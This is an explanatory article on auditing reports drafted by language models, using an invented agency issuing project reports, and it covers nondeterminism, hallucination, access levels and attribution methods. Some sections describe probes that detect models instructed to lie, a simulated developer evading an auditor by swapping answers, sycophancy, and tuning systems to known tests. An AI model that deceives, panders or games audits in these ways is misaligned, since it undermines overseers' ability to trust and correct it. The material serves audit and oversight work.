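# Auditing reports written by AI systems, with opaque and partly transparent models

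## What it means to audit a report written by an AI system

Many organisations now use language models, programs that generate text from statistical patterns in their training data, to write first drafts of documents that other people act on, such as risk reports, project reports, audit papers and policy briefs. An institutional report is a document that an organisation issues, internally or publicly, and that others use to make decisions. To audit a report is to check it systematically against stated criteria. The auditor is someone who did not produce the report, and keeps evidence that a third person can re-examine. A report or system is auditable if people can carry out such a check and support its result with evidence.

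In the AI literature, "audit" usually refers to auditing a model rather than a document. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes AI audits as structured evaluations of how well models and methods meet specific desiderata. Such audits are useful, but they do not replace checking the reports, because a good model can produce a bad report.

The example throughout is an invented public agency that funds construction and repair projects and issues 6,000 one-page project reports a year. Each report has one of four status labels ("on track", "at risk", "off track", "insufficient evidence") and about 40 factual claims, which adds up to about 240,000 claims a year. A claim is a single statement that can be true or false on its own. If one claim in a hundred were false, and the errors fell at random, about a third of the reports would contain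 at least one false claim.

Project offices supply ledger extracts, schedules and inspection notes. A language model, which the agency rents from an outside provider, drafts the report from these records. A project officer reviews the draft, corrects it and signs it. The agency's internal audit unit, which does not draft or sign reports, audits both the reports and the system that produces them. The agency's directors read the reports and move money based on them.

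### How a language model produces the draft

A language model works in tokens, pieces of text that may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, go through the steps with small numbers. The model takes all the text it has so far, its context, and computes one raw score $z_i$ for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula turns the scores into probabilities:

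$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is a setting called temperature. Another piece of software, the decoder, then picks one token and appends it to the context, and the computation repeats for the next token. A one-page report takes hundreds of these rounds.

In Hydari and Iqbal's toy case, a customer-service system has four possible next tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask a question, or deny the request. Their scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, which give probabilities of about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2% at temperature 1. The top option rises to 87% at temperature 0.5 and falls to 45% at temperature 2. A decoder that always takes the top token looks up the order every time, while one that samples at temperature 1 does something else in more than a third of runs. A model writing a project report picks the word after "Status:" in the same way. The scores depend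 on the records in the context, but no step checks the chosen label against those records.

Sampling can make a model give different text for the same request. Setting the temperature to zero makes the decoder always take the top token, but the text can still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes sending an openly available Qwen model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, which produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

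The cause is that servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so a different order gives slightly different scores, which can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. When the researchers rewrote the computation so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 texts came out identical. The rewritten computation was slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, the best deterministic version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. The problem persists, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) starts from the observation that a prompt can give different tokens alone and in a batch.

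An agency that rents its model cannot control the batches. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that providers may also put a new version of a model behind an unchanged name, and the ledger may have changed between Monday's draft and Tuesday's. So an auditor who reruns an old request and gets a different report has learned little about how the old one was produced. A rerun also doesn't show whether the report is true. The two versions of Feynman's birthplace differ but are both correct, and a model can repeat a false sentence as consistently as a true one.

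*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why models write fluent but false text. In its opening example, a leading open model was asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The first reason is that birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has learned what text about birthdays looks like will produce dates of the right form whether or not it has the right date. This holds even if every sentence in the training data is true. If 20% of the birthday facts in that data appear exactly once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong after its first stage of training. Later stages could teach it to abstain, but the second reason is that most of the tests developers care about give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know",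 so a model that always answers outscores one that admits uncertainty.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two other accounts alongside this one: a mathematical argument that no language model can be free of falsehoods across all possible inputs, and evidence that training on human ratings favours answers people agree with. Better tests would help a good deal if Kalai and colleagues are right, but if the mathematical argument is the one that matters in practice, an institution can only manage and disclose the errors.

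Which of these accounts is right makes little difference to the agency. What a bridge repair had cost by 31 March, like a person's birthday, can't be inferred from patterns in other data, and it appears in no training data. If the records given to the model don't include the figure, the model has invented any figure the draft gives for it, however natural the sentence sounds.

### Four questions an auditor may ask

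Suppose the draft on that bridge repair contains the sentence "The project has spent 62% of its budget." The ledger extract in the model's context shows 3.1 million spent out of 5.0 million. The context does not include an invoice for 0.4 million that has been in someone's inbox for three weeks.

- **Truth:** is the claim true? No. With the invoice, spending stands at 70%.
- **Support:** does the claim follow from the evidence supplied? Yes. 3.1 divided by 5.0 is 0.62.
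- **Reconstruction:** can someone work out afterwards how the report came about? Yes, provided the agency kept the ledger extract, the instructions to the model, the model's version, the draft and the officer's edits.
- **Explanation:** can anyone explain the model's own computation? No. Nobody at the agency can trace how the model's parameters turned that extract into "62".

One sentence passes on support and reconstruction but fails on truth and explanation. The next sentence in the draft, "The contractor finished the foundations in March", might be true even though no record in the context mentions foundations. An officer who knows the site would let it through, but this is a bad habit, because the next unsupported sentence will look the same and may be wrong.

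Perez (2026), in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, built a test that separates whether a claim is true from whether it is supported. Software computes a short brief about a neighbourhood (population, shops, streets within walking distance), and a model answers questions from it. Each claim in the answer is labelled for its source (the brief or the model's training) and for its correctness. Each case also contains a planted falsehood that the brief refutes. Perez ran sixteen model configurations on three cities, ten times each, and found that resistance to the planted falsehood depended more on a model's family and generation than on its size. Three cities are too few to rank the models. The double labelling is the useful part, because an accuracy score alone cannot distinguish a model that used the brief from one that ignored it and happened to be right.

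Supported claims do tend to be true more often than unsupported ones. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), claims supported by their attached citations scored highest for factuality (3.47 for ChatGPT), and claims with no basis in any retrieved page scored lowest (2.84). Checking support is therefore a decent way to find likely errors, but it would never catch the unentered invoice.

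A claim can match the words and numbers in the evidence and still be unsupported. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) uses the example of a claim that an account exceeded its limit. The evidence can contain the right account and the right numbers even though the balance is below the limit. The paper also defines a score, the number of supported claims divided by the number of checkable claims, so a project report with 38 supported claims out of 40 would score 95%. If a report has no checkable claims, or the evidence is missing, the paper recommends that the auditor record that fact instead of awarding a perfect score.

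Reconstruction needs an audit trail, a time-ordered record of events and decisions, kept so that anyone can detect later changes to it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes such a record for a model's training, deployment and monitoring. Even a complete trail may not show whether the evidence supports each claim. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, observe that the logs of AI research systems contain the searches, retrieved papers and code, but no link from each claim to the passage that backs it. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, similarly object that a reviewer who can see every event must still work out which ones matter for a given conclusion. When a page has 40 claims, working this out is most of the labour.

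The terms used to discuss explanation have no settled meanings. Debevoise's *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), a law firm's blog post, notes that many official definitions are inconsistent and defines "interpretability" as how understandable and helpful an output is to its intended user. Machine-learning researchers mostly apply the word to the model itself, and it has that sense here. An inherently interpretable model is one whose computation a person can read and follow, such as a short points table. Other models can be given post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of an output that a separate method, or the model itself, produces afterwards. Many language models also generate stated reasoning, or chain of thought, which is text that sets out steps towards the answer.

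An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output. Sounding plausible is not enough. Casper and colleagues cite a report by the US standards institute NIST which asks for the same thing, an explanation that "correctly reflects the reason for generating the output". (Perez uses "faithfulness" for something else, a model's adherence to the brief, which belongs under support.)

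Debevoise argues that an institution usually doesn't need this fourth question answered. A bank that refuses a mortgage in the United States must give its specific reasons, but nobody expects the loan officer to explain how every factor weighed against every other, and she probably couldn't. This is mostly right for the agency, because a director who doubts the 62% needs the ledger, not a map of the model's parameters. But the bank must still give its main reasons, and Debevoise concedes that a language model's own answer to "why?" almost certainly won't be accurate. If the agency wants dependable reasons for an "off track" label, it has to get them from somewhere other than the model's account of itself.

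### Black box, gray box, white box

A model is a black box when the institution sees only its inputs and outputs. White-box access means the institution can also see the model's weights (the learned numbers that define it), its internal activations (the values it computes along the way) and its gradients (which measure how its output would change if the weights changed). "Gray box" refers to access between these two, and writers use the term for three quite different things.

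In security testing, and in Casper and colleagues' paper, "gray-box" describes what an auditor may see, not the model itself. Gray-box access is limited access to a model's inner workings, for instance to some activations or to the probabilities of the candidate tokens.

In engineering, the term "gray-box" describes how a model was built. *Recovering Governing Equations from Solution Data* (2026) sorts models by how much structure the modeller fixes beforehand. Gray-box models have some known structure and some parts learned from data. *Equation discovery with Bayesian tree-adjoining grammars* (2026) gives a clear example that combines Morison's equation, a physical formula for the force of waves on a structure, with a flexible learned component. In the simplest version of a gray-box model, the modeller fits the physics first and then trains the learned part on the remaining error. At the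 agency, a model that combined an explicit rule for budget and schedule with a learned forecast of delay would be gray-box.

*Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (Pinacho-Davidson, 2026) applies the term to an application built on a language model. The model itself may stay completely opaque, and the auditor examines everything around it: the organisation's rules, the retrieval of documents, the external tools and the logs.

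A single system can be gray in all three ways. If the agency's provider returns token probabilities, the audit unit has gray-box access. If a written rule sets the status and a learned forecast feeds into it, the status comes from a hybrid model. And since the agency owns the records, the instructions and the logs, the whole system is a gray-box application whatever the provider discloses. Knowing the application helps auditors with support and reconstruction, but doesn't reveal any more of the model's computation. Token probabilities give some information about that computation, but none about the missing invoice. From here on, "gray-box access" means partial access to a model, "hybrid model" means explicit structure combined with learned parts, and "gray-box application" means an opaque model inside known surroundings. "Gray-box system" is the general term for anything people can partly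 inspect.

### The order of the work

Before it issues any report, the agency has to determine what its auditors can test with the access they have and how far an explanation of a model counts as evidence. Both affect whether it should choose an opaque model or a partly transparent one. It must then define the four status labels precisely enough that two people with the same records would pick the same one, fix the facts the model may state in a typed record called an evidence contract, and decide what to log. Once reports are finished, it checks their claims and sources. It sets the amount of human review last, because that depends on how many of the 240,000 claims the earlier steps have already dealt with.

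## What an auditor can test with each level of access

The agency's audit unit can query the rented model and inspect the application around it, but it can read only the parts of the provider's training documents that the provider publishes. Each further level of access allows new tests, though even full access to the weights wouldn't enable the unit to find the missing invoice.

### Outputs only

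Anyone with an account has black-box access, and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that external researchers often have only that. At the agency, an auditor runs a black-box test by giving a copy of the drafting system a bundle of project records and reading the status and claims it produces.

The simplest test is to run one bundle many times and count how often the status changes. The auditor keeps the records, instructions, model version and temperature fixed. She decides beforehand what counts as a change, for instance any status other than the one in the issued report. She spreads the runs over several days, because runs from the same minute may share server conditions and so provide less evidence than independent runs would.

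Suppose the issued report has the status "at risk". The auditor generates it 20 times, and 17 runs give "at risk" while 3 give "on track". The observed rate of change is 15%, but 20 runs are few, so she needs a range. The Wilson interval is a standard formula that behaves well with small counts. Here $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ the number of runs, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

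With 3 changes in 20 runs, the interval goes from about 5% to 36%, and 30 changes in 200 runs would narrow it to about 11% to 21%.

The 20 runs show that identical records don't always produce the same status, so a single draft is weak evidence for "at risk". Getting "at risk" in 17 of the 20 runs doesn't make it correct, because a model can repeat a mistake. The auditor also can't conclude that 15% of the agency's 6,000 reports would change on a rerun, because all 20 runs used one project's records, and that project may be a borderline case. To estimate the agency-wide rate, she needs to take a random sample of reports and run each one several times.

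*LLM4Trust* (2026) uses a measure that suits such a sample, the inconsistency rate, which is the share of test items for which five runs did not all give the same output. Five runs take little compute but often fail to reveal inconsistency. A report that gets a different label in 15% of runs would still get five identical labels in about 44% of five-run tests.

The agency also needs to decide who has the burden of proof. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts from a presumption and drops it only if the evidence against it is strong enough. Its example is a New York City law that requires "statistically significant" bias audits of hiring software without stating the presumption. If the auditor presumes that the software complies, an employer does best by releasing as little data as possible.

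Suppose the agency's rule is that the status may change in at most 10% of reruns. If the auditor presumes compliance, 3 changes in 20 reruns don't prove a breach, because a system with a rate of exactly 10% would produce 3 or more about a third of the time. If she presumes a breach, even 20 reruns without a change don't prove compliance, because the same system would produce that result 12% of the time. Proving compliance by the usual 5% standard takes at least 29 reruns, if none of them changes the status. Presuming a breach is safer because directors use these labels to allocate money, but the agency should choose the presumption before anyone sees the results.

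#### Why temperature zero does not settle it

The text can still vary between runs when the temperature is set to zero, as the Feynman experiment showed. *PromptResponse* (2026) reports a 2025 study by Atil and colleagues, who ran five models on eight tasks at settings meant to be deterministic and found that accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs. *GYROval* (2026) adds that hosted models currently come with no guarantee of identical output.

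*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) ran the same questions 50 times alongside changing sets of other questions and recorded how much each token's probability moved. Probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly moved, while those between about 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably. Rounding shifts all the scores by similar amounts, but the formula that turns scores into probabilities makes those shifts matter only when the leading tokens have close scores. Temperature zero is therefore least dependable for borderline projects, where the agency most needs a stable label.

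Some models don't let users set the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports this limit for GPT-5 and describes running the model three times on the same task instead. The success rate stayed close to 96% in each run, but the number of valid test cases was the same in all three runs for only 33 of 43 requirements. An agency could likewise see a steady overall score while the labels of individual projects changed between runs.

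Temperature zero can also hide uncertainty. If the model gives "at risk" a probability of 0.85 and "on track" 0.15, the decoder will choose "at risk" nearly every time, and the repeated runs will look reassuringly consistent. The auditor should test at the temperature the agency uses for real reports. If that temperature is zero, the auditor should also test at a higher one.

#### Changing the records

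An auditor can measure how stable the system is by running it repeatedly, but this doesn't show whether it responds to the right things. To test that, the auditor changes one item in a copy of the records, runs the system on it, and compares the result with what the agency's definitions require.

| Change to the records | Expected effect on the status |
|---|---|
| Put the ledger rows in a different order | None |
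| Replace the contractor's name with another | None |
| Write "3,100,000" instead of "3.1 million" | None |
| Raise spending from 62% to 108% of budget | A worse status |
| Move the forecast completion date nine months past the deadline | A worse status |
| Remove every inspection note | "Insufficient evidence", if the definition requires a note |

Cen and Alur give a formula from fairness research that covers the first three rows:

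$$D(f(x), f(x')) \le L\,d(x,x')$$

Here $f$ is the system, $x$ and $x'$ are two inputs, $d$ measures how far apart the inputs are in ways that matter, $D$ measures how far apart the outputs are, and $L$ is a constant. If two bundles differ only in row order, $d$ is zero, so their outputs must match.

A system that gives different answers on identical records will sometimes give a different answer after a harmless edit too, so the auditor has to compare the edited runs with plain reruns. If the status changes in 3 of 20 plain reruns and 5 of 20 runs with reordered rows, the difference is too small to show that row order matters. If it changes in 12 of the 20 reordered runs, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred.

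She can then report that row order affects the status, but she can't say why. Casper and colleagues warn that explanations based on changing a model's inputs often fail to identify the real causes. A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still reason in a biased way.

#### Planting errors and retesting

The auditor can also plant known errors in test records, such as a total that doesn't match its rows, an inspection dated before construction began, or a progress note that puts spending at 26% when the ledger shows 62%. A good draft should flag these errors. If the system's drafts flag 18 of 20, the 95% Wilson interval for its detection rate is about 70% to 97%.

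This rate covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. Casper and colleagues point out that a finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but can't rule out failures without further assumptions. They also warn that developers who know the tests can correct the output on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. The audit unit should therefore keep its test bundles away from whoever tunes the drafting system.

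All these results apply to one version of one model. *PromptResponse* cites work by Chen and colleagues, who found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. GPT-4 is an old model, but the agency rents its current one on similar terms. The agency should keep a fixed set of bundles with agreed labels and run them before accepting any new version. It should also run them on a schedule, because the provider may change the model without notice. Fu and colleagues mention research that compares outputs over repeated queries to detect when a provider has substituted a cheaper model.

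Frequent retesting causes false alarms. A monthly test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Cen and Alur note that reusing the same test data across audits also undermines the statistical guarantees. After a failed monthly test, the auditor should run a larger test on fresh bundles before anyone blames the provider.

### Token probabilities

An institution that rents its model gets token probabilities, the mildest form of gray-box access, only if the provider offers them.

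If the status comes first in the draft, the token probabilities at that point can largely replace repeated runs. In a single draft, the token that begins "at risk" might have a probability of 0.84 and the one that begins "on track" 0.15. At temperature 1, an auditor would then expect about 3 "on track" labels in 20 runs. The audit unit could collect these probabilities for all 6,000 reports with almost no extra computation and send the reports where the two are closest to a person.

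Fu and colleagues similarly suggest that the probabilities from one run could show how susceptible a text is to hardware variation, but they don't test this as a method. They measured fairly small models, each on a single chip, though the pattern was much the same across four models and four kinds of chip.

If the model writes a paragraph of analysis before the status, it may give "at risk" a probability of 0.99 because the paragraph already supports that label. In a second draft, it could write a different paragraph and give "on track" 0.99. The auditor couldn't detect this instability from either probability alone and would still need repeated runs.

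A high probability also doesn't mean that a claim is true, since the model might give the false "62" in the bridge report a probability of 0.99. A low probability can be equally misleading, because the model divides probability among "62%", "about 60%" and "3.1 million", which could all fill the same place in the sentence. Auditors can use token probabilities to decide which reports to check first, but they shouldn't pass a report on the basis of high probabilities.

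### The surrounding application

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) lists what an investigator has at this level: the logs, the instructions in force, the store of retrieved documents, and the records of tool use. An organisation that deploys someone else's model, like the agency, typically has this access. A regulator who arrives after an incident typically starts with only the outputs and needs the organisation's cooperation to get more.

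With these materials an auditor can establish which records reached the model, whether the ledger extract was out of date, and whether a written rule or the model chose the status. She can also test the parts separately. If a draft contains a wrong figure, she replaces the retrieved documents with a correct set assembled by hand and runs the draft again several times. If the error disappears, retrieval probably caused it; otherwise, the instructions or the model probably did. Casper and colleagues count the inability to study components separately among the main weaknesses of black-box audits, and the agency can overcome much of it without the provider's help.

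Pinacho-Davidson proposes making this layer the centre of the audit, and argues that institutions renting a model should put their effort where they have control because they can't force the provider to reveal its training or governance. The proposal borrows the "zero trust" principle from cybersecurity, under which an organisation trusts no component by default and verifies each interaction.

The proposed audit has two stages. In the first, automated tools such as Garak and Promptfoo send the model ordinary and hostile prompts and record bad behaviour. The auditor scores the severity of each problem by the harm it could do and how easily it was provoked, so a problem that appears in ordinary use scores higher than one that takes an elaborate attack.

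In the second stage, the auditor uses severity to assess risk, taking into account the actual users, the sector and the institution's rules. At the agency, an invented number would matter more in the budget line than in the project's history. The auditor also tests whether the application retrieves relevant documents and whether its answers agree with the institution's sources.

The system would also produce a digitally signed "explainability report" for every relevant interaction, listing the context, the retrieved sources and the components involved. The signature lets others detect later changes to the report, but it doesn't show that the report was complete when the system signed it. Despite its name, the report helps more with reconstructing the interaction than with explaining the model's computation.

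The framework does not cover the model's internals or the provider's conduct, which Pinacho-Davidson accepts as a limit of auditing an opaque model. A more serious gap for the agency is that the 62% claim would pass a test of agreement with institutional sources, because the source itself was incomplete. The paper reports no trial of the framework, so nobody yet knows how many errors it would catch or what it would cost to run. Still, the framework's focus on records and retrieval is sensible, because the agency can inspect and fix both.

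### Weights and activations

White-box access lets an auditor use the model's gradients to search for inputs that make it fail, retrain it to bring out hidden abilities, and examine its activations. Developers have this access to their own models. An institution can get most of it by running an open-weight model (one whose weights the developer has published) on its own machines.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the benefit with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor who sees only outputs can do no more than collect examples in which the model did or didn't pander to a user's politics. If she also has access to activations, she can test whether the model internally represents the user's politics. If no classifier can recover that information from the activations, she has stronger evidence that the model won't pander on that basis. At the agency, she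 might run the same test for a project officer's remark that the project "feels on track".

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured what such access adds. In one experiment, they trained small detectors, called probes, to tell whether a language model was lying. They used four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, and counted a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and wrongly answered a question it otherwise got right.

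Each probe received a score from 0.5, which is no better than guessing, to 1, which is perfect separation. The average score was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's internal layers, and 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and access to one layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, it reached 0.98, and access to more layers added little.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't seen in training. With the most data and access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind of lie it fell to about chance. More training data often made this worse, perhaps because the probes had learned the details of one type of lie. An invented bridge cost differs even more from the lies in training, since nobody instructed the model to deceive, so a lie detector finding nothing is not a good reason to clear a project report.

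### Training and deployment documents

Casper and colleagues use "outside-the-box access" to mean access to information about how a developer built and deployed a model, including its code, training data and internal test results. With this access, the agency could learn whether the provider had tested the model on financial summaries and what weaknesses it found. The agency could also check whether its old reports were in the training data. If they were, a test that used those reports might measure the model's memory instead of its ability to read a ledger.

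Documents can expose a questionable decision early. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking formula gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which amplified emotional posts. Cen and Alur argue that an audit of the formula might have made the company justify or drop that choice. But documents can't establish how the finished model behaves. Cen and Alur explain that the same training data or training procedure can produce many different models, depending on the rest of the process.

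*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside access still depends on the developer's discretion and is often limited to black-box access. Two developers gave a few evaluators more access in late 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff received company hardware and access to internal systems, but not to customer data or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

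In November, OpenAI announced a pilot with METR and three other organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering model checkpoints, source code and training data "based on what each evaluation needs". *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the part played by one participant, Apollo Research, as six people working inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access".

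Critics object that this is less than the "employee-like access" OpenAI's chief executive promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for these assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that the company can withhold information from Apollo and choose which employees Apollo's staff may interview.

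The agency can't obtain this kind of access. It can read what the evaluators publish, but they study questions such as whether a model works against its developer's controls. The agency couldn't learn from that work how well the model summarises a ledger.

### Whether outputs are enough

Casper and colleagues conclude that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit, which is compatible with Cen and Alur's conclusion that it is the necessary minimum.

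Cen and Alur argue that querying the finished model produces evidence about the actual system, whereas training documents describe many possible ones. They compare querying to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to also being able to inspect every part. Black-box tests, which rely only on queries, also protect trade secrets, work on different models without redesign, and can cover situations that haven't occurred yet. But Cen and Alur say that these tests can't reveal a developer's intentions, and that a statistical test may not show whether the model erred in a specific case. Casper and colleagues also consider queries useful, but want deeper access when the stakes call for more scrutiny.

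They differ only on how far to trust black-box results. Cen and Alur write that these results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system would behave in practice, although they list manipulation as an open problem. Casper and colleagues warn about developers who know the tests, which suggests that this guarantee is too strong.

Goyal, Cen and colleagues built 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a dishonest developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. A probe given only the final predictions did no better than guessing, however much data or computing power it had, because honest and dishonest answers looked equally plausible from outside. Access to the raw score and some of the internal layers improved detection.

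In another experiment, they estimated how differently 1,650 small classifiers treated two groups of people. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was large enough, while internal access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The classifiers in both experiments had just five inputs, so the numbers won't carry over to a language model that writes reports, but the reason for the difference probably will. A gap between two averages is a property of the outputs, so an auditor can measure it by collecting more of them, whereas a single output doesn't show whether an answer was swapped.

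The audit unit can use more runs to answer the agency's question about how often a status changes. Checking whether the provider is serving the model it sold may need the provider's cooperation. Casper and colleagues ask auditors to disclose the access and methods behind their results. The agency could do this with a short note in each audit, stating that the auditors had full access to the records and the application, queried a named model version repeatedly, and had no access to the model's internals.

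## How far explanations of a model count as evidence

An auditor who can't read a model's internals can still get explanations of it. Software can score how much each input contributed to an output, many language models write out their reasoning, and researchers have built tools that trace the computation inside open-weight models. These explanations are evidence about the model only if they are faithful. Researchers usually test this by changing the model or its input and checking whether the explanation changes to match.

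### Feature attribution

Feature attribution methods divide the credit for one output among the model's inputs. They work best on models with few inputs, such as the learned delay forecast that the agency might combine with a written status rule. Banks use two of these methods, SHAP and LIME, to justify approving or refusing loans, according to CFA Institute's *Explainable AI in Finance* (2025). The agency's auditor might use them to investigate why the forecast gives a bridge project a 36% risk of delay.

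Suppose the project has two warning signs, a missing permit and a late first inspection. The forecast gives a risk of 10% for a project with neither, 20% with only the missing permit, 16% with only the late inspection, and 36% with both. Together the two signs add 26 percentage points, but separately they add 10 and 6. The other 10 points come from the combination, and an attribution method needs a rule for assigning them to the signs.

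SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. It adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. If the permit comes first, it adds 10 points and the inspection then adds 16. If the inspection comes first, it adds 6 and the permit then adds 20. The permit's average is 15 points and the inspection's is 11, which makes 26 in total. The general formula is:

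$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, $S$ is a group of inputs that doesn't include input $i$, and $v(S)$ is the forecast when only the inputs in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of orderings in which the inputs before $i$ are exactly those in $S$. With 20 inputs there are more than a million groups, so SHAP software usually estimates the average from a sample.

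LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the project and runs the model on each one. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original, and uses the formula's coefficients as the explanation.

Gradient methods directly calculate how fast the output changes with each input, which requires access to the model's weights. To apply them here, suppose that each warning sign can be partly present, with strengths $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1, and that the forecast in percent is $10 + 10a + 6b + 10ab$. This formula gives the same four risks as before. When both signs are fully present, the gradient is 20 for the permit and 16 for the inspection. Integrated Gradients, a variant, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one. If the baseline is a project with neither sign, it gives 15 and 11, the same as SHAP.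 LIME gives about 20 and 16 if its copies stay close to the project, and 15 and 11 if it weights the four combinations equally.

These methods give different numbers for the same forecast, though each number is calculated correctly. If the agency obtained the permit, the risk would fall by 20 points, from 36% to 16%. The figure of 15 is an average over two orderings, and no single change to any project would produce it. A director who reads "missing permit: 15 points" will probably think getting the permit would lower the risk by that much.

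#### Baselines and correlated inputs

SHAP and Integrated Gradients explain the difference between a project and a baseline, so someone has to choose the baseline. Suppose the analyst compares the bridge with projects that all had late inspections. The starting risk is then 16%, the permit gets 20 points and the inspection gets none, although neither the model nor the bridge has changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) found that the baseline also affected how well Integrated Gradients performed on real data. The paper says that nobody can know the right baseline in advance without strong knowledge of the data and the model.

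Correlated inputs cause a different problem. If missing permits and late inspections nearly always occur together, the forecast has learned from very few projects that had only one of them. Its 20% and 16% are then guesses about unfamiliar projects, but SHAP still uses them to divide the credit. A conditional version of SHAP avoids such cases by filling in each unknown input with values that usually accompany the known ones. But if the model ignores inspections completely, and late inspections always come with missing permits, the conditional version still gives the inspection half the credit. Bilodeau and colleagues cite two papers that found this kind of error, with large scores for completely irrelevant inputs.

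#### Checking that the explanation depends on the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether some popular explanations depend on the model at all. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a classifier to its answer. In one test, the researchers replaced the classifier's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. In another, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

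A method that describes what the model learned should give very different maps in both tests. Plain gradients passed, and so did GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed when the weights were randomized, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

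The signs of the Integrated Gradients scores stopped matching the originals almost as soon as the researchers randomised the network's top layers, but the outline of a bird was still visible in the map. Someone who looked only at the map could have accepted it as an explanation even though the network could no longer recognise birds.

Later papers dispute how much these tests show. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed on composite images in which only one object determined the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, in image tests, randomizing the model's weights changed the explanations from every tested method that left the gradients unmodified, including a form of SHAP. So failing one experiment doesn't show that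 a method fails everywhere, and passing is only a minimum requirement.

The agency could run a similar check on its delay forecast by training a copy on shuffled outcomes, so that no input predicts delay. If the missing permit still ranks first by a similar margin in the copy's explanation, the explanation method isn't describing what the forecast learned from real projects. This would take little time for a small model, and the auditor should ask for it before accepting any attribution chart.

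#### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues studied whether an auditor can use attribution scores to answer practical questions, such as whether increasing one input would raise the output. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline. It is linear if each input gets the score it would get alone whenever the model adds up separate effects.

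Suppose the auditor uses the scores to decide whether a model has some behaviour. Sensitivity is the chance that she detects the behaviour in a model that has it, and specificity is the chance that she clears a model that doesn't, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states:

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, so the scores are not guaranteed to do better than guessing. The proof shows that for any score and any behaviour near the project in question, some model has exactly that score and that behaviour. Two models can therefore have the same score even when one model's output rises with the input and the other's falls.

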